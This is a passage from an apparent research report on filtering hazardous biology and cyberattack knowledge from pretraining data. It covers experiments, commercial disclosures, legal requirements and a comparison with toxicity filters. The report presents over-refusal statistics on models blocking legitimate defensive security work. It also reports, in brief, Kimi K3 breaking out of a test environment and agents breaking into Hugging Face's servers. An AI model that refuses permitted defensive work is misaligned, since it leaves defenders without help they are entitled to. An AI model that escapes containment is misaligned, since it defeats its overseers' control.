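Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended the idea to several subjects at once. They added small modules to a model, one each for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialised code (represented by the programming language Lisp). Removing a module removes most of the model's ability in that subject. A single training run produced five versions of the model at a fifth of the cost of training them separately.

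In models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, the results closely followed those of data filtering, presumably including its side effects on neighbouring subjects. When labels were incomplete, the modules removed the target abilities far better than filtering did, but this advantage again concerns target text that the labels missed. As in the earlier experiments, the measure of general ability is too broad to reveal a loss confined to one neighbouring subject.

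The practical advantage of selective access of the kind Anthropic has proposed is that a mistake in labelling virology text would affect only users without the virology module. Shilov and colleagues found that their method needed adjusting for this purpose. With the standard version, the model was poor at biology even before deletion, with a penalty of 85%. A looser version reduced this to 30%, but it also reduced the penalty after deletion from 99% to 88%.

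### Rewriting or marking the text

A developer can also change suspect text instead of hiding it from the model. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) scored web pages for harmfulness from 0 to 5. They used a language model to rewrite pages scoring 1 to 3 in an educational style, with added context and warnings, in a way meant to keep the facts. They turned pages scoring 4 or 5 into conversations in which an assistant refuses a harmful request, then used a model to rewrite those conversations as articles on ethics.

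The method was designed to change how models behave when asked for generally harmful content, including harassment, discrimination, fraud, sexual material and hacking. It was not designed for CBRN knowledge. Models trained on raw web text complied with 38.8% of harmful requests after some further training on harmless data. Training only on pages with a score of 0 raised this to 43.8%, while adding the rewritten pages lowered it to 33.6%. Adding the refusals and the articles on ethics as well lowered it to 20%. Scores on general benchmarks stayed about the same as for raw text.

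Rewriting a page avoids losing all of it, and Maini and colleagues hoped that it would preserve knowledge of events such as the Holocaust. But their own example shows that rewriting can still remove a lot of information. The original page describes a postcard of the lynching of three Black men in Duluth, Minnesota, in 1920, and adds that such postcards were popular souvenirs. The rewritten version is a conversation between a parent and a child. The excerpt in the paper adds trees that the original doesn't mention, and leaves out the place, the year, the souvenirs and the fact that the victims were Black. It speaks of disrespect for "people who are different from us".

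This page is identity content, and it would count as saved in a removal rate. Rewriting kept the document but lost and distorted facts inside it, which is harder to detect than collateral removal. Maini and colleagues read examples by hand while designing their instructions to the language model, but general benchmarks can't measure how many such details survived.

Rewriting faces a more basic obstacle with weapons-related text, because it is supposed to keep the facts and change their framing, whereas a hazard filter is supposed to remove certain facts. Rewriting could still help with adjacent text, for example by keeping the general science in a paper and leaving out a sensitive detail. Someone would then have to decide which details are sensitive, the same judgement a classifier makes about documents or tokens.

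Lee, Han and Yun (2026) propose in *Mark, Don't Erase* to keep hazardous sentences unchanged and put a special marker next to them. They argue that hazardous knowledge and legitimate expertise share too much vocabulary and reasoning for suppression to be selective. After exposing a model to the marked text, they train it to refuse hazardous questions unless the marker is present. Users' questions don't contain the marker, so the model refuses the hazardous ones.

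The method removes nothing from the corpus, so no harmless text is lost. But across models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, it retained 93% of the original performance on MMLU, so the models lost some general ability. It also lacks the main advantage of filtering, because the hazardous knowledge stays in the model, where further training might bring it out.

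## Cyberattack content: where attack and defence share the same text

A search of research papers and news on 4 December 2026 found no published measurements of the effects of a pretraining filter aimed specifically at cyberattack knowledge. The search did not cover every developer's system card, so it may have missed some. The closest research experiment is by Roland and colleagues, whose removable modules included one for cybersecurity. Their general tests could not show a loss in a neighbouring subject such as systems programming.

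The filter that Anthropic tested in 2025 covered only CBRN weapons, so the model's unchanged score on computer code doesn't measure what a model loses when developers remove security text. The survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) describes filters with a different purpose, which remove insecure code so that models write safer programs. These filters could hurt defenders too, since a model that has seen little insecure code may be worse at spotting it, much as models trained on toxicity-filtered text were worse at spotting toxicity.

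### Moonshot's removal of security data

The closest commercial case is Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model that the Chinese developer Moonshot AI announced in October 2026. According to the company's disclosures, summarised in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the model became steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws during training, although nobody had set out to teach it this. Moonshot traced the improvement to security content in the text used for mid-training (a stage between pretraining and the final training) and to security tasks in reinforcement learning, where a model practises tasks and learns from its successes. The company removed the security material from both stages and kept the general coding tasks.

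Moonshot then tested two versions of the model on recently disclosed flaws in real software. The version trained with the security material solved 90.5% of the tasks within three attempts, and the one trained without it solved 81.0%. The failure rate doubled, from 9.5% to 19%, but the version trained without the material was still much better at these tasks than the model's predecessor, Kimi K3.

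This is weak evidence about pretraining filters. Moonshot changed two stages at once and did not report their separate effects. Maier describes the new model as built on the same base as Kimi K3, so Moonshot apparently left the original pretraining corpus alone. The announcement gives no information about the training data, so the removal rate is unknown. The coding scores that Maier lists compare the released model with its predecessor and its competitors, not with the version that had the security material, so they can't show how much the removal reduced ordinary programming ability. The benchmark is also Moonshot's own, and The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* notes that the results have not been independently verified.

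Other developers have disclosed less. In *Anthropic releases Opus 4.7*, the company mentions experimenting with ways to "differentially reduce" the model's cyber abilities during training, but doesn't describe them. According to thezvi, in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, the model was ahead of Opus 4.6 overall and about level with it on cyber tasks. A selective reduction would produce this pattern, but nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether the experiments caused it without a normally trained version for comparison. Ding and Anderson, in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, report that Tencent reduced the cyber functions of its Hy4 model before releasing it in November 2026, but they don't describe the method.

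### Why adjacent text is harder to separate

Much of what the biology filter removed by mistake, such as an article about a cancelled basketball tournament, was easy to recognise as harmless without training in virology. In computer security, attackers and defenders often use the same documents. Administrators read vulnerability notices to learn which products to update, and attackers can use the same notices to choose targets. A patch repairs a flaw but also reveals where it was. Incident reports describe what intruders did so that other organisations can recognise it, and courses for defenders explain how attacks work. Both sides look for new flaws in ordinary systems code.

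Defenders also attack systems, with the owner's permission. In InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект все частіше відмовляється допомогти у питаннях кібербезпеки* (2026), Chris Anley, chief scientist at the security company NCC Group, explains why. A suspected flaw may be unreachable in practice or depend on a rare configuration, and it is almost impossible to confirm the danger without trying to reproduce the flaw. A controlled attack shows how urgent the repair is, and repeating it afterwards shows whether the repair works. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) likewise reports that security teams often use "proofs of concept", which demonstrate that a flaw is real, to understand and fix vulnerabilities.

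The overlap makes precision hard to define as well as hard to achieve. If a filter removes an incident report, one competent reader might call the removal correct and another might call it a false positive, and reading the report more carefully wouldn't resolve the disagreement. The same discard set could have a precision of 20% or 80% depending on the labelling rule. Smaller filtering units, like those in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, don't help when a single sentence is useful to both attackers and defenders.

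Some defenders train models on this kind of text. TechTarget's *Cisco, former Google, Meta experts train cybersecurity LLM* describes how a group at Cisco narrowed 200 billion tokens down to the 5 billion most relevant to cybersecurity, then used them to train a version of Meta's Llama 3 for security work. A broad cyber filter would remove much of the same text.

### Facts or general skill?

Much of the ability to attack computers may be general programming skill, such as understanding unfamiliar code and working through a long problem without losing track. A filter could remove that skill only by making the model a worse programmer. The overlap between attack and defence would matter less if attacking computers depended on a separate body of facts.

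The best evidence on this comes from unlearning, which trains a finished model to lose particular knowledge. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), which introduced the test, applied four unlearning methods to a small model called Zephyr-7B, targeting biology and cyber knowledge together. The table shows the results for the paper's own method, which removed the most target knowledge and lowered the overall MMLU score the least. Guessing would score 25%. The last column is calculated from the other two.

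| Test | Before | After | Share of margin over guessing lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP, cyber questions | 42.9 | 24.9 | all |
| MMLU, computer security | 63.0 | 50.0 | 34% |
| MMLU, college computer science | 50.0 | 47.0 | 12% |
| MMLU, virology | 52.4 | 22.9 | all |
| MMLU, college biology | 65.3 | 64.6 | 2% |
| MMLU, all subjects | 58.5 | 57.0 | 4% |

The cyber score fell to the level of guessing while computer science hardly changed, which seems to count against the claim that cyber ability can't be separated from general skill. But MMLU has only 100 questions on each of the two computing subjects, so chance could easily explain the 3-point drop in computer science. Chance is a less likely, but possible, explanation for the 13-point drop in computer security. If the larger drop is real, it resembles the loss in virology but is less severe. In both cases the damage was to the legitimate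 subject closest to the target, and the overall score barely changed.

Less selective methods did more harm. One of them, SSD, lowered the cyber score only to 34.0 but cut the computer science score from 50 to 38 and the overall MMLU score from 58.5 to 41.5.

None of these tests required a model to write a program, however. WMDP's cyber questions are multiple-choice, so they mostly measure facts, and a model could fail them all and still be good at finding flaws in code. They also measure dangerous facts imperfectly. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) reports that human raters examined 128 of the cyber questions and judged 20 to be harmless, including one that asks which command changes a file's permissions. A method that removed only dangerous knowledge should leave a model able to answer those. If Zephyr-7B had kept its original accuracy on that share of the questions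 and guessed at the rest, it would have scored:

(108 × 25% + 20 × 42.9%) ÷ 128 ≈ 27.8%

The model scored 24.9%, which suggests that the unlearning also removed some everyday computing knowledge. The expected score was probably higher than 27.8%, because questions about everyday commands should be easier than average.

The cyber questions are also less closely tied to any particular body of text than the biology questions are. WMDP comes with collections of documents that a model is supposed to forget. *SHRED* (2026) checked whether these collections contained any keyword of seven or more characters from each correct answer. It found a match for 92.9% of the biology answers but only 46.1% of the cyber answers, and many of the matches were coincidences. The comparison is crude, and cyber answers may more often be short commands or numbers with no long keyword. Still, *SHRED* concludes that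 many WMDP questions depend on knowledge from outside the collections. A pretraining filter modelled on the cyber documents would therefore probably miss much of what the questions test.

Evidence from practical tasks suggests that skill matters more than knowledge. Moonshot's test used recently disclosed flaws, and a model can't have memorised documents about a flaw that became public after its training data was collected. The model still solved 81% of the tasks without the security material. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* (2026) compares that model's predecessor with the strongest closed models and finds that they seem to differ less in basic security knowledge than in how reliably they work through long tasks. Developers want that reliability for every kind of work, so they are unlikely to give it up.

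Together, the results suggest that a filter could remove many security facts with only a modest loss of general computing knowledge, but that a capable model would keep much of its ability to attack. A proper test would compare two models, one trained with the security text and one without, on attack, defence and ordinary programming.

### Refusals and vetted access

In 2026 the large American developers relied mainly on controlling how people use the finished model, whatever they did to its training data. Public versions refuse many security requests, but vetted defenders can apply for wider access through schemes such as Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program and OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber. According to InternetUA, OpenAI's scheme permits malware analysis, reverse engineering and the checking of patches, and has further levels of approval for riskier work such as controlled exploit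 development. Microsoft's *MAI Cyber 1 Flash Model Card* describes a model that only reviewed customers can use and that was also trained to do defensive tasks, such as patching bugs, but not offensive ones.

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) measured how often language models refuse legitimate security work. It used 2,390 legitimate requests that students had made to three models while defending live systems in the US National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition. The models refused 291 of the requests (12.2%), with individual rates of 19.5%, 10.2% and 6.6%. Campbell (2026), in *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders*, breaks the refusals down by task.

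| Defensive task | Share of requests refused |
|---|---|
| System hardening (making a system harder to attack) | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |

The models refused 30.5% of requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", and 11.2% of comparable requests without them. Stating that the work was defensive did not remove the difference. *Defensive Refusal Bias* calls this vocabulary the dominant predictor of refusal, but only about 5% of the requests contained it, judging by the published rates. Those requests would account for roughly 38 of the 291 refusals, so most refusals must have had another cause.

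The figures are also dated. Promptfoo, a company that catalogues weaknesses in language models, lists the models as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, all from 2024. The figures remain relevant to filters because developers use such models to label training data, as O'Brien and colleagues did with Llama 3.3. Labelling a document differs from answering a request, but a model with the same tendency when labelling would mark defensive text as hazardous.

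Complaints from 2026 show that newer models still block defensive work. When intruders attacked the coding platform OpenCode in October, leading models at first helped its staff investigate, then refused once the staff tried to upload suspicious code. OpenCode had to get special access from OpenAI to continue the investigation, according to 72news.ru's *Нейросети отказались расследовать хакерские атаки из-за систем защиты* (2026), which summarises a report by Axios. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, had a similar problem after OpenAI's agents broke into its servers in July. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that Claude models mistook Hugging Face's reverse engineering for an attack, and that the company used open-weight models in its investigation.

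Vetting solves only part of the problem. In techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), a software engineer says Claude found a security flaw in his own product, but the safeguards then stopped it from making a one-line repair. He objects that applying for an exemption from the safeguards means waiting several working days, handing over an identity document and giving up any exemption from data retention. InternetUA also reports industry complaints that, even after vetting, the same request may get a full answer one day and a refusal the next.

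### Refusal errors and removal errors

Users could make these complaints because they could see the refusals. The engineer knew the model had stopped and could look for another tool. OpenCode could ask for access, and a developer that receives enough complaints can loosen a classifier without retraining the model. Researchers could count refusals in a set of real requests without access to the training data.

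Someone who uses a filtered model gets no such signal. If a filter has removed the incident reports that would have helped a model recognise an intrusion, the model may overlook the intrusion or give a confident wrong answer. The user will probably blame the model's general quality. To find the cause, someone would have to compare the model with one trained on the missing reports, and the developer would have to train the model again to correct the problem.

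Refusal systems can also limit answers without telling users. Homeland Security News Wire's *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War—to Itself* reports that Anthropic apologised in June 2026 after its Fable 5 model had done this to users suspected of trying to copy its technology. But Anthropic chose to apply the safeguard that way and could reverse the choice.

Defenders can sometimes repair a removal by pasting a missing notice into the prompt or training an open-weight model on security text. Cisco trained one on 5 billion tokens, about 17 times as much text as O'Brien and colleagues used in their longest attempt to restore filtered biology knowledge. A filter that is useful against attackers because it resists retraining is equally expensive for defenders to undo. Few hospitals or small software companies could afford to do what Cisco did.

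### The case for filtering anyway

Refusals offer little protection once a developer publishes a model's weights. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told CBS News that safeguards on such models are "effectively meaningless" because users can bypass them. Criminals can use models that refuse nothing, while defenders who rely on commercial models have to apply for permission. Filtering the training data could at least reduce the knowledge of attacks that everyone gets from the published weights, and the biology experiment suggests that the effect can survive some retraining.

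The danger is already real. NIST, the US standards agency, tested Kimi K3 on a simulated company network, and the model completed the whole 32-step attack in one of ten attempts. NIST concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own if someone gave it initial access, though the simulation had no active defenders. Ding and Anderson report that hackers used a DeepSeek model against organisations in 14 countries. They also mention that Kimi K3 broke out of a test environment at the UK AI Security Institute. This suggests another use for filtering, because a model that knows less about attacks may be easier to contain.

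Even a modest reduction could matter if an operation needs several successes in a row. At Moonshot's success rates, a model would complete all ten of ten independent tasks of this kind 37% of the time with the security material and 12% of the time without it. Real attackers can retry failed steps or choose easier targets, so the practical benefit would be smaller.

A narrow filter might target collections of working malware, ready-made attack tools and instructions for breaking into particular systems. It would leave vulnerability notices, patches, incident reports, textbooks and ordinary code in the corpus. Since attackers and defenders use the same vocabulary, the filter would have to rely more on a document's source and type than on the terms it contains. Removing vulnerability notices would achieve little, because a model with web access can look them up.

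Even this filter would make a model less useful to malware analysts, because it would be trained on fewer examples, although analysts can usually supply the program they are studying. The filter might also protect less than Moonshot's result suggests, because some of the 9.5-point reduction probably came from removing practice tasks, which a pretraining filter would not affect.

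## What developers disclose about the hazard filters they use

Most public knowledge about hazard filters comes from research experiments. Companies that release large models usually describe their own filters in a sentence or two, if at all, though OpenAI has disclosed more than most.

### OpenAI's CBRN filter

OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports that the company used its Moderation API, a classifier for harmful text, and other "safety classifiers" to remove data that could contribute to harmful content or information hazards, such as child sexual abuse material, hateful content, violence and CBRN. OpenAI presents toxicity filtering and hazard filtering as a single step, so the comparison between them is more than an analogy. However, the card doesn't specify which classifier handled which kind of text, so the CBRN filtering may have worked quite differently from the rest.

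OpenAI calls filtering pretraining data an additional layer of defence. It says that most of its effective safety work comes after pretraining, because filters can't deal with harms that depend on context.

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models. Its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) says the company filtered their pretraining data for harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge", by reusing the CBRN filters from GPT-4o. Neither card gives a removal rate or an error rate where it describes the filters.

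Even if OpenAI had measured the filter's errors for GPT-4o, the figures might not apply to gpt-oss. GPT-4o's training text ended in October 2023 and gpt-oss's in June 2024, and OpenAI describes the newer corpus as focused on science, technology, coding and general knowledge. If the newer corpus contained more biology, the same filter at the same threshold would probably have removed a larger share of it, including more legitimate text.

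*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), a companion paper by OpenAI researchers, reports that the company also reduced several biology datasets by a factor of about two. If it kept a random half of the documents, it dropped harmless and hazardous text at the same rate. In a dataset where 1% of the documents were hazardous, 99% of those dropped would then be harmless. But if the company normally repeats these datasets during training, it may only have repeated them less often, without dropping any document entirely.

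Wallace and colleagues looked for an effect by comparing gpt-oss with o4-mini, an OpenAI model with similar scores on general tests but without the same reduction in its biology data. They trained both models to stop refusing requests, then tested them on biology. They had expected gpt-oss to be at a disadvantage, but its scores were "not off trend". They concluded that this kind of filtering had produced no easy gains in safety.

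The same result is good news for biologists, since the model apparently lost little useful knowledge when its biology data was halved. This fits the finding by Longpre and colleagues that a model can do without a body of text if the rest of the corpus covers the same material. However, the comparison is loose because the two models may differ in many other ways, and it tests the reduction in biology data, not the CBRN filter. OpenAI would have needed a version of gpt-oss trained without the filter to measure the filter's effect.

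The model card's health results don't fill this gap. They include HealthBench, which tests models on realistic conversations about health. The larger gpt-oss model nearly matched o3, then one of OpenAI's strongest models, so the filter probably didn't remove most medical writing. But a model could do well in such conversations and still do poorly on questions about, say, how laboratories weaken a virus to make a vaccine.

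### Meta, Google and others

Meta says that its protections for Muse Spark, a model it launched in April 2026, start with "filtering the data the model learns from". When it announced the model, Meta listed this filtering among the reasons that Muse Spark refuses requests about biological and chemical weapons. Filtering is an unusual explanation for refusals, since it is mainly meant to keep a model from knowing the answer.

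Muse Spark seems able to answer most of the questions in WMDP correctly. In Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, it scores 88.4% on the biology questions, compared with 88.7% for GPT-5.4 and 90.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. With 1,273 questions, chance could explain gaps of this size. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* scored about 35% on a harder selection of the questions. Before adding safeguards, Meta rated Muse Spark "high risk" in chemistry and biology.

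Meta's filter may have been much narrower than the one in Deep Ignorance, perhaps covering explicit weapons instructions but not the published science that WMDP tests. In that case, it probably removed little legitimate biology. Or the filter may have been broad, and Muse Spark may have been capable enough to learn the material anyway from the remaining text. Knowing the removal rate could help distinguish these cases.

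Google's descriptions are similarly brief. Stranisci and Hardmeier quote the 2023 Gemini report, in which Google says it filtered out harmful content "based on our policies". They also quote a 2024 report on Gemma, Google's family of open-weight models, in which Google mentions heuristics and classifiers that remove "harmful or low-quality content". Outsiders would learn little from a single removal rate for that filter, because most of the removed pages might be badly written rather than harmful.

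The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes filters for duplicates, personal data and content that is "not safe for work". It leaves detection tailored to "individual harms" for later. So at least one developer was still building the older kind of safety filter at that time and had not yet described a filter for weapons knowledge.

Anthropic wrote in July 2026 that companies limit access to dual-use knowledge through classifiers and refusal training. That suggests commercial developers make little use of pretraining filters, though Anthropic can't know everything its competitors do.

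The table compares what developers say where they describe their filters. "None" means that the description gives no such information.

| Model | Text removed | Method | Removal rate | Error rate | Effect on legitimate science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | CBRN, hateful content, violence, child sexual abuse material | Moderation API and safety classifiers | None | None | None |
| gpt-oss | Harmful content, especially on biosecurity | GPT-4o's CBRN filters, plus less biology data | None for the filter; several biology datasets halved | None | Biology scores in line with o4-mini's |
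| Gemma | Harmful or low-quality content | Heuristics and classifiers | None | None | None |
| Muse Spark | Not specified | "Filtering" | None | None | None |
| Claude Opus 5 | Illegal content | Filtering, scoring, moderation and blocking | None | None | None |
| Beam | Duplicates, personal data, "not safe for work" content | Automated filtering | None | None | None |

In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues observed that several leading developers had mentioned filtering their pretraining data, but none had given precise details of what they filtered, how, how much, or how they judged the result. The table largely supports this. The halved biology datasets are a partial exception because the developer disclosed an amount, though not how the filter worked. Anthropic published the methods and effects of Chen and colleagues' experiment, but that was research on a smaller model, not an account of a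 commercial one.

### A survey of 55 technical reports

Stranisci and Hardmeier found the same vagueness in descriptions of filters for harmful text generally. They collected 55 technical reports, mostly for models ranked highly on six public leaderboards, and searched them for words such as "filter", "toxic" and "hate". They sorted the models by how their developers had kept harmful text out of the training data. The largest group was ten models, including GPT-4, DeepSeek-V3, Grok-2 and an early Claude, whose reports mentioned no method.

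Stranisci and Hardmeier describe how developers became more open about their filters, then less so. Developers of early models such as BERT paid no attention to harmful text. Around 2021, after researchers had begun to criticise the biases of language models, some developers published their filters along with the results. Most now release neither the filtering scripts nor the results, with exceptions such as Dolma. Many still follow the standard templates for documenting a model, but fill them with what Stranisci and Hardmeier call "very generic descriptions".

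The figure of 55 makes the evidence for a decline look more systematic than it is. The survey doesn't count how many reports disclosed their filters each year. Its sample also changes over time, because academic groups built many of the older models and companies built most of the recent ones. The average could therefore fall without any developer becoming more secretive. Two of the ten reports that don't mention filters cover Alpaca and Zephyr, whose developers further trained other groups' models and so had no pretraining filter of their own to document.

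The survey was about harm to vulnerable groups, and its search terms did not include weapons, biology or security, so it can't show whether developers disclose less about hazard filters than they used to. The survey still shows that outsiders often lack the information needed to repeat the C4 audit on newer corpora, even for the older, less sensitive kind of filter.

### Reasons for secrecy

A researcher interviewed in Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) says companies avoid revealing how they pretrain their models because of competition and copyright. She isn't sure whether they filter hazardous knowledge. The copyright concern applies to discarded text too, because a list of the documents a company removed would show that it had copied them.

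Developers also withhold details for security reasons. In its *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* (2026), Meta says it withholds details of its safeguards to avoid weakening them. O'Brien and colleagues published their code and models but withheld the filtered documents "in an abundance of caution". The documents removed by an accurate hazard filter would be a ready-made collection of hazardous text that an attacker could use to retrain a filtered model.

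This justifies withholding the documents, and perhaps the blocklist, but not the removal rate. Knowing that a filter removed 3% of a corpus, or 20% of its immunology papers, would hardly help anyone build a weapon. An attacker can study a chat classifier and rephrase a request to get past it, but can't change what an existing model learned. At most, an attacker could write new pages that future filters would miss.

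Companies already publish comparable figures for other safeguards. Meta reports that Muse Spark wrongly refused 8.0% of prompts in one test of harmless requests and 11.0% in a test of benign cybersecurity requests. Users can see from these figures how much legitimate work the safeguard blocks, and the figures don't reveal how to defeat it.

### An informal account from Anthropic

In early 2026, an Anthropic employee who works on preventing misuse explained on X why the company had not adopted pretraining filters against chemical and biological weapons. According to the employee, removing only text directly about such weapons had a fairly small effect on what models could do. Broader filters had mixed results, and making them work would probably have required removing so much biology and chemistry that models would be far less useful to scientists. Models can also increasingly look up what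 they don't know. The employee preferred classifiers that monitor conversations, which are easier to update.

Users of an online forum then debated whether this was evidence against filtering. Kyle O'Brien, speaking for himself, welcomed the account but asked what Anthropic had measured:

- How much did dangerous abilities fall, compared with legitimate knowledge of neighbouring subjects?
- Was the filter a simple blocklist, or did it have several stages?
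- Did the researchers replace the removed documents with harmless ones on similar subjects, or otherwise try to restore lost knowledge?
- Did they use textbook-style questions, or practical tasks written by experts?
- Did they run these experiments at all, or extrapolate from simpler ones?

The question about replacement matters because O'Brien said that replacing the removed text with general biology prevented most of the loss in his own project. If Anthropic's researchers didn't try this, they may have blamed filtering for damage that was partly avoidable.

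The employee's account and the results of Chen and colleagues seem to conflict, but both could be right because they set different standards. Chen and colleagues asked whether a filter could lower WMDP scores, and reported a drop with no significant loss elsewhere. The employee asked whether a filter could make a capable model, with tools, "truly unhelpful" to someone making a weapon, and a filter that lowers the scores could easily fail to do that.

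The expected loss of legitimate science is the part of the account that matters most for the question of collateral removal. An employee of a large developer gave it as a reason for not using a broad filter, so some people inside these companies take the problem seriously. But the account contains no figures, and its claim about broad filters is partly a prediction about work that Anthropic did not do. It supports the view that a broad filter would remove legitimate science, but it doesn't show how much would be lost or how broad the filter would have to be.

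O'Brien also suggested a way to reduce that drawback. A developer could train one model on filtered text for the general public and then, for registered biologists, continue training a copy on the discarded text. Anthropic has objected that filtering requires a separate training run for each version of a model, but these two versions would share most of their training. Registered users would also get a model trained on the papers that were wrongly removed. Everyone else would still have the filtered model, including students and doctors who had not registered.

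### Evo 2 and a boundary anyone can read

In 2025, the Arc Institute and its collaborators released Evo 2, a model trained on DNA sequences instead of prose. They excluded from the training data the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi, but kept those of viruses that infect bacteria. They reported that the model performed poorly on the excluded genomes and did about as well as chance at predicting how mutations affect the proteins of human viruses.

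This rule removes a lot of harmless material, so the filter's precision is very low when judged by whether each excluded virus could serve as a weapon. It excludes plant viruses that have never infected a person, and adeno-associated viruses, which gene therapists use to carry genes into patients' cells and which aren't known to cause disease. Vaccine researchers also can't rely on the model for the viral proteins they study.

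However, researchers can find out what the model lacks before they use it. A gene therapist who reads the rule knows to use another tool or train the model further on the missing genomes. Someone using gpt-oss isn't told which parts of biology it may lack.

Language model developers would struggle to write an equally clear rule. Genome databases record which organism a sequence comes from and often what that organism infects, but web pages have no comparable label. A developer could still publish the definition it gave its classifier and report which legitimate subjects lost the most text to the filter.

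### What the law requires

Disclosure laws deal mainly with the data a developer used. The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish "a sufficiently detailed summary about the content used for training". The European Commission's template for these summaries, issued in July 2025, also asks for a general description of how the provider avoids or removes illegal content. Virology papers are legal, so a provider could give this description without mentioning a hazard filter. Anthropic's summary for Claude Opus 5, for instance, describes only the removal of illegal content.

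The Act requires more in the technical documentation that providers must keep for regulators. This has to cover "curation methodologies (e.g. cleaning, filtering, etc.)", which would include a hazard filter. But the EU's AI Office sees this documentation only on request, and the public doesn't see it. Providers also have to describe only their method, so a provider could describe its classifier in full without estimating how much legitimate text it removed.

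The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act, gives "filtering and cleaning training data" as an example of a safety measure. Companies that sign its safety chapter report on such measures to the AI Office for their most capable models. These reports could give regulators a fuller account of hazard filters than any public model card does, but the Code doesn't require companies to report a removal rate or an error rate.

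California's AB 2013, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of generative AI systems to publicly post a high-level summary of their datasets, including "whether there was any cleaning, processing, or other modification to the datasets" and its intended purpose. A developer that uses a hazard filter could apparently satisfy that clause by writing that it had filtered the data to make the model safer.

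## Where the precedent holds and where it fails

C4's blocklist is the best-documented toxicity filter, and the biology filter in Deep Ignorance is the best-documented hazard filter. The table compares them.

| Feature | C4's blocklist | Deep Ignorance's biology filter |
|---|---|---|
| Origin of terms or labels | A list that Shutterstock kept for search suggestions | Terms that a language model took from PubMed papers, plus labelled papers, rewritten papers and web pages |
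| Unit of removal | Whole document, after one match | Whole document, after two matches and, in some versions, a classifier's review |
| Removal rate | 7.6% of documents | 8.42% of pretraining documents (blocklist alone) |
| Known precision | No overall figure; 64% and 78% in small samples of pages mentioning "gay" and "lesbian" | 44% and 58% on test sets; roughly 11% on web pages, by estimate |
| Who bears the loss | Speakers of minority dialects, LGBTQ people, readers of medical and legal text | Probably people who need specialist biology and medicine, though nobody has measured it |
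| Who could check | Anyone, once researchers had posted the corpus with and without the blocklist | The team that built it; outsiders would have to run the filter again |

The similarity between the two removal rates is weak evidence that the filters behave alike, because a developer can get almost any rate by changing the number of terms or the number of matches required. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) used a third blocklist to remove discussion of AI from the corpus used in *Deep Ignorance*, and the blocklist removed 9.30% of the text.

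The precision figures are even harder to compare. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav et al., 2026) tested four toxicity filters, including the Shutterstock list, on sentences from Common Crawl. Two linguistics students then read 500 of the sentences and would have kept 88.5% of those that a filter had flagged. Taken literally, this means the filters' precision was about 11%, the same as the estimate for the biology blocklist. But the researchers deliberately oversampled sentences on which the automated systems disagreed, so the sample has too many doubtful cases to represent everything the filters flagged.

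### Words, labels and averages

Both filters use vocabulary as a sign of meaning, and larger models can have the same problem. Stranisci and colleagues also tested three guardrails, models of about 8 billion parameters each that screen a chatbot's conversations for harmful content. Two of the three agreed moderately with the Shutterstock list, with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.5 (0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement). Some agreement is desirable, since words on the list often do appear in sexual text. But the students would have kept 91.3% of the sentences that a guardrail had flagged. Automated systems flagged one sentence comparing a drag queen in a story with the late activist Sylvia Rivera, which the students would have kept.

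The problem with filtering by words is only partly the same in biology. A reader can usually tell from the sentence whether someone is using a slur as an insult or to describe themselves, but a technical term means the same thing in a harmless paper and a hazardous one, so the reader has to judge what the paper could be used for. Better language models should therefore correct C4-like mistakes, such as the removal of the basketball article, more easily than mistakes about papers on infectious disease.

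In both cases, the labels also came from a different kind of text than the corpus. The toxicity classifier used for Dolma was trained on online comments, and another that Stranisci and colleagues tested was trained on posts from Reddit communities banned for abuse. O'Brien and colleagues added rewritten papers and web pages to reduce this problem, which gave their classifier's training set the following composition.

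| Kind of document | Labelled as target text | Labelled as harmless | Share labelled as target text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original papers and similar documents | 15,231 | 59,041 | 21% |
| Versions rewritten by a language model | 45,801 | 18,575 | 71% |
| Web pages | 6,485 | 53,051 | 11% |

The remedy may have introduced a new bias. Most of the rewritten lectures, exams and articles were labelled as target text, so the classifier could have learned to treat a language model's style as a sign of hazardous content. The few published examples of removed documents can't show whether this happened.

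The team also gave the classifier documents on offensive computer security as examples of harmless text, because the classifier was meant to target biology. It still removed a programmer's question about making software harder to reverse-engineer. A classifier given harmless examples of a subject from one kind of document may still flag that subject in a forum post.

Average scores hide losses in small subjects in both cases, but the loss is harder to measure in virology than in African American English. Researchers can test a model on inoffensive tweets in the dialect, which toxicity filters were never meant to remove. A low virology score might only show that the filter removed what it was meant to remove, so an auditor would first need questions that only legitimate knowledge helps to answer.

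### The cost of a missed document

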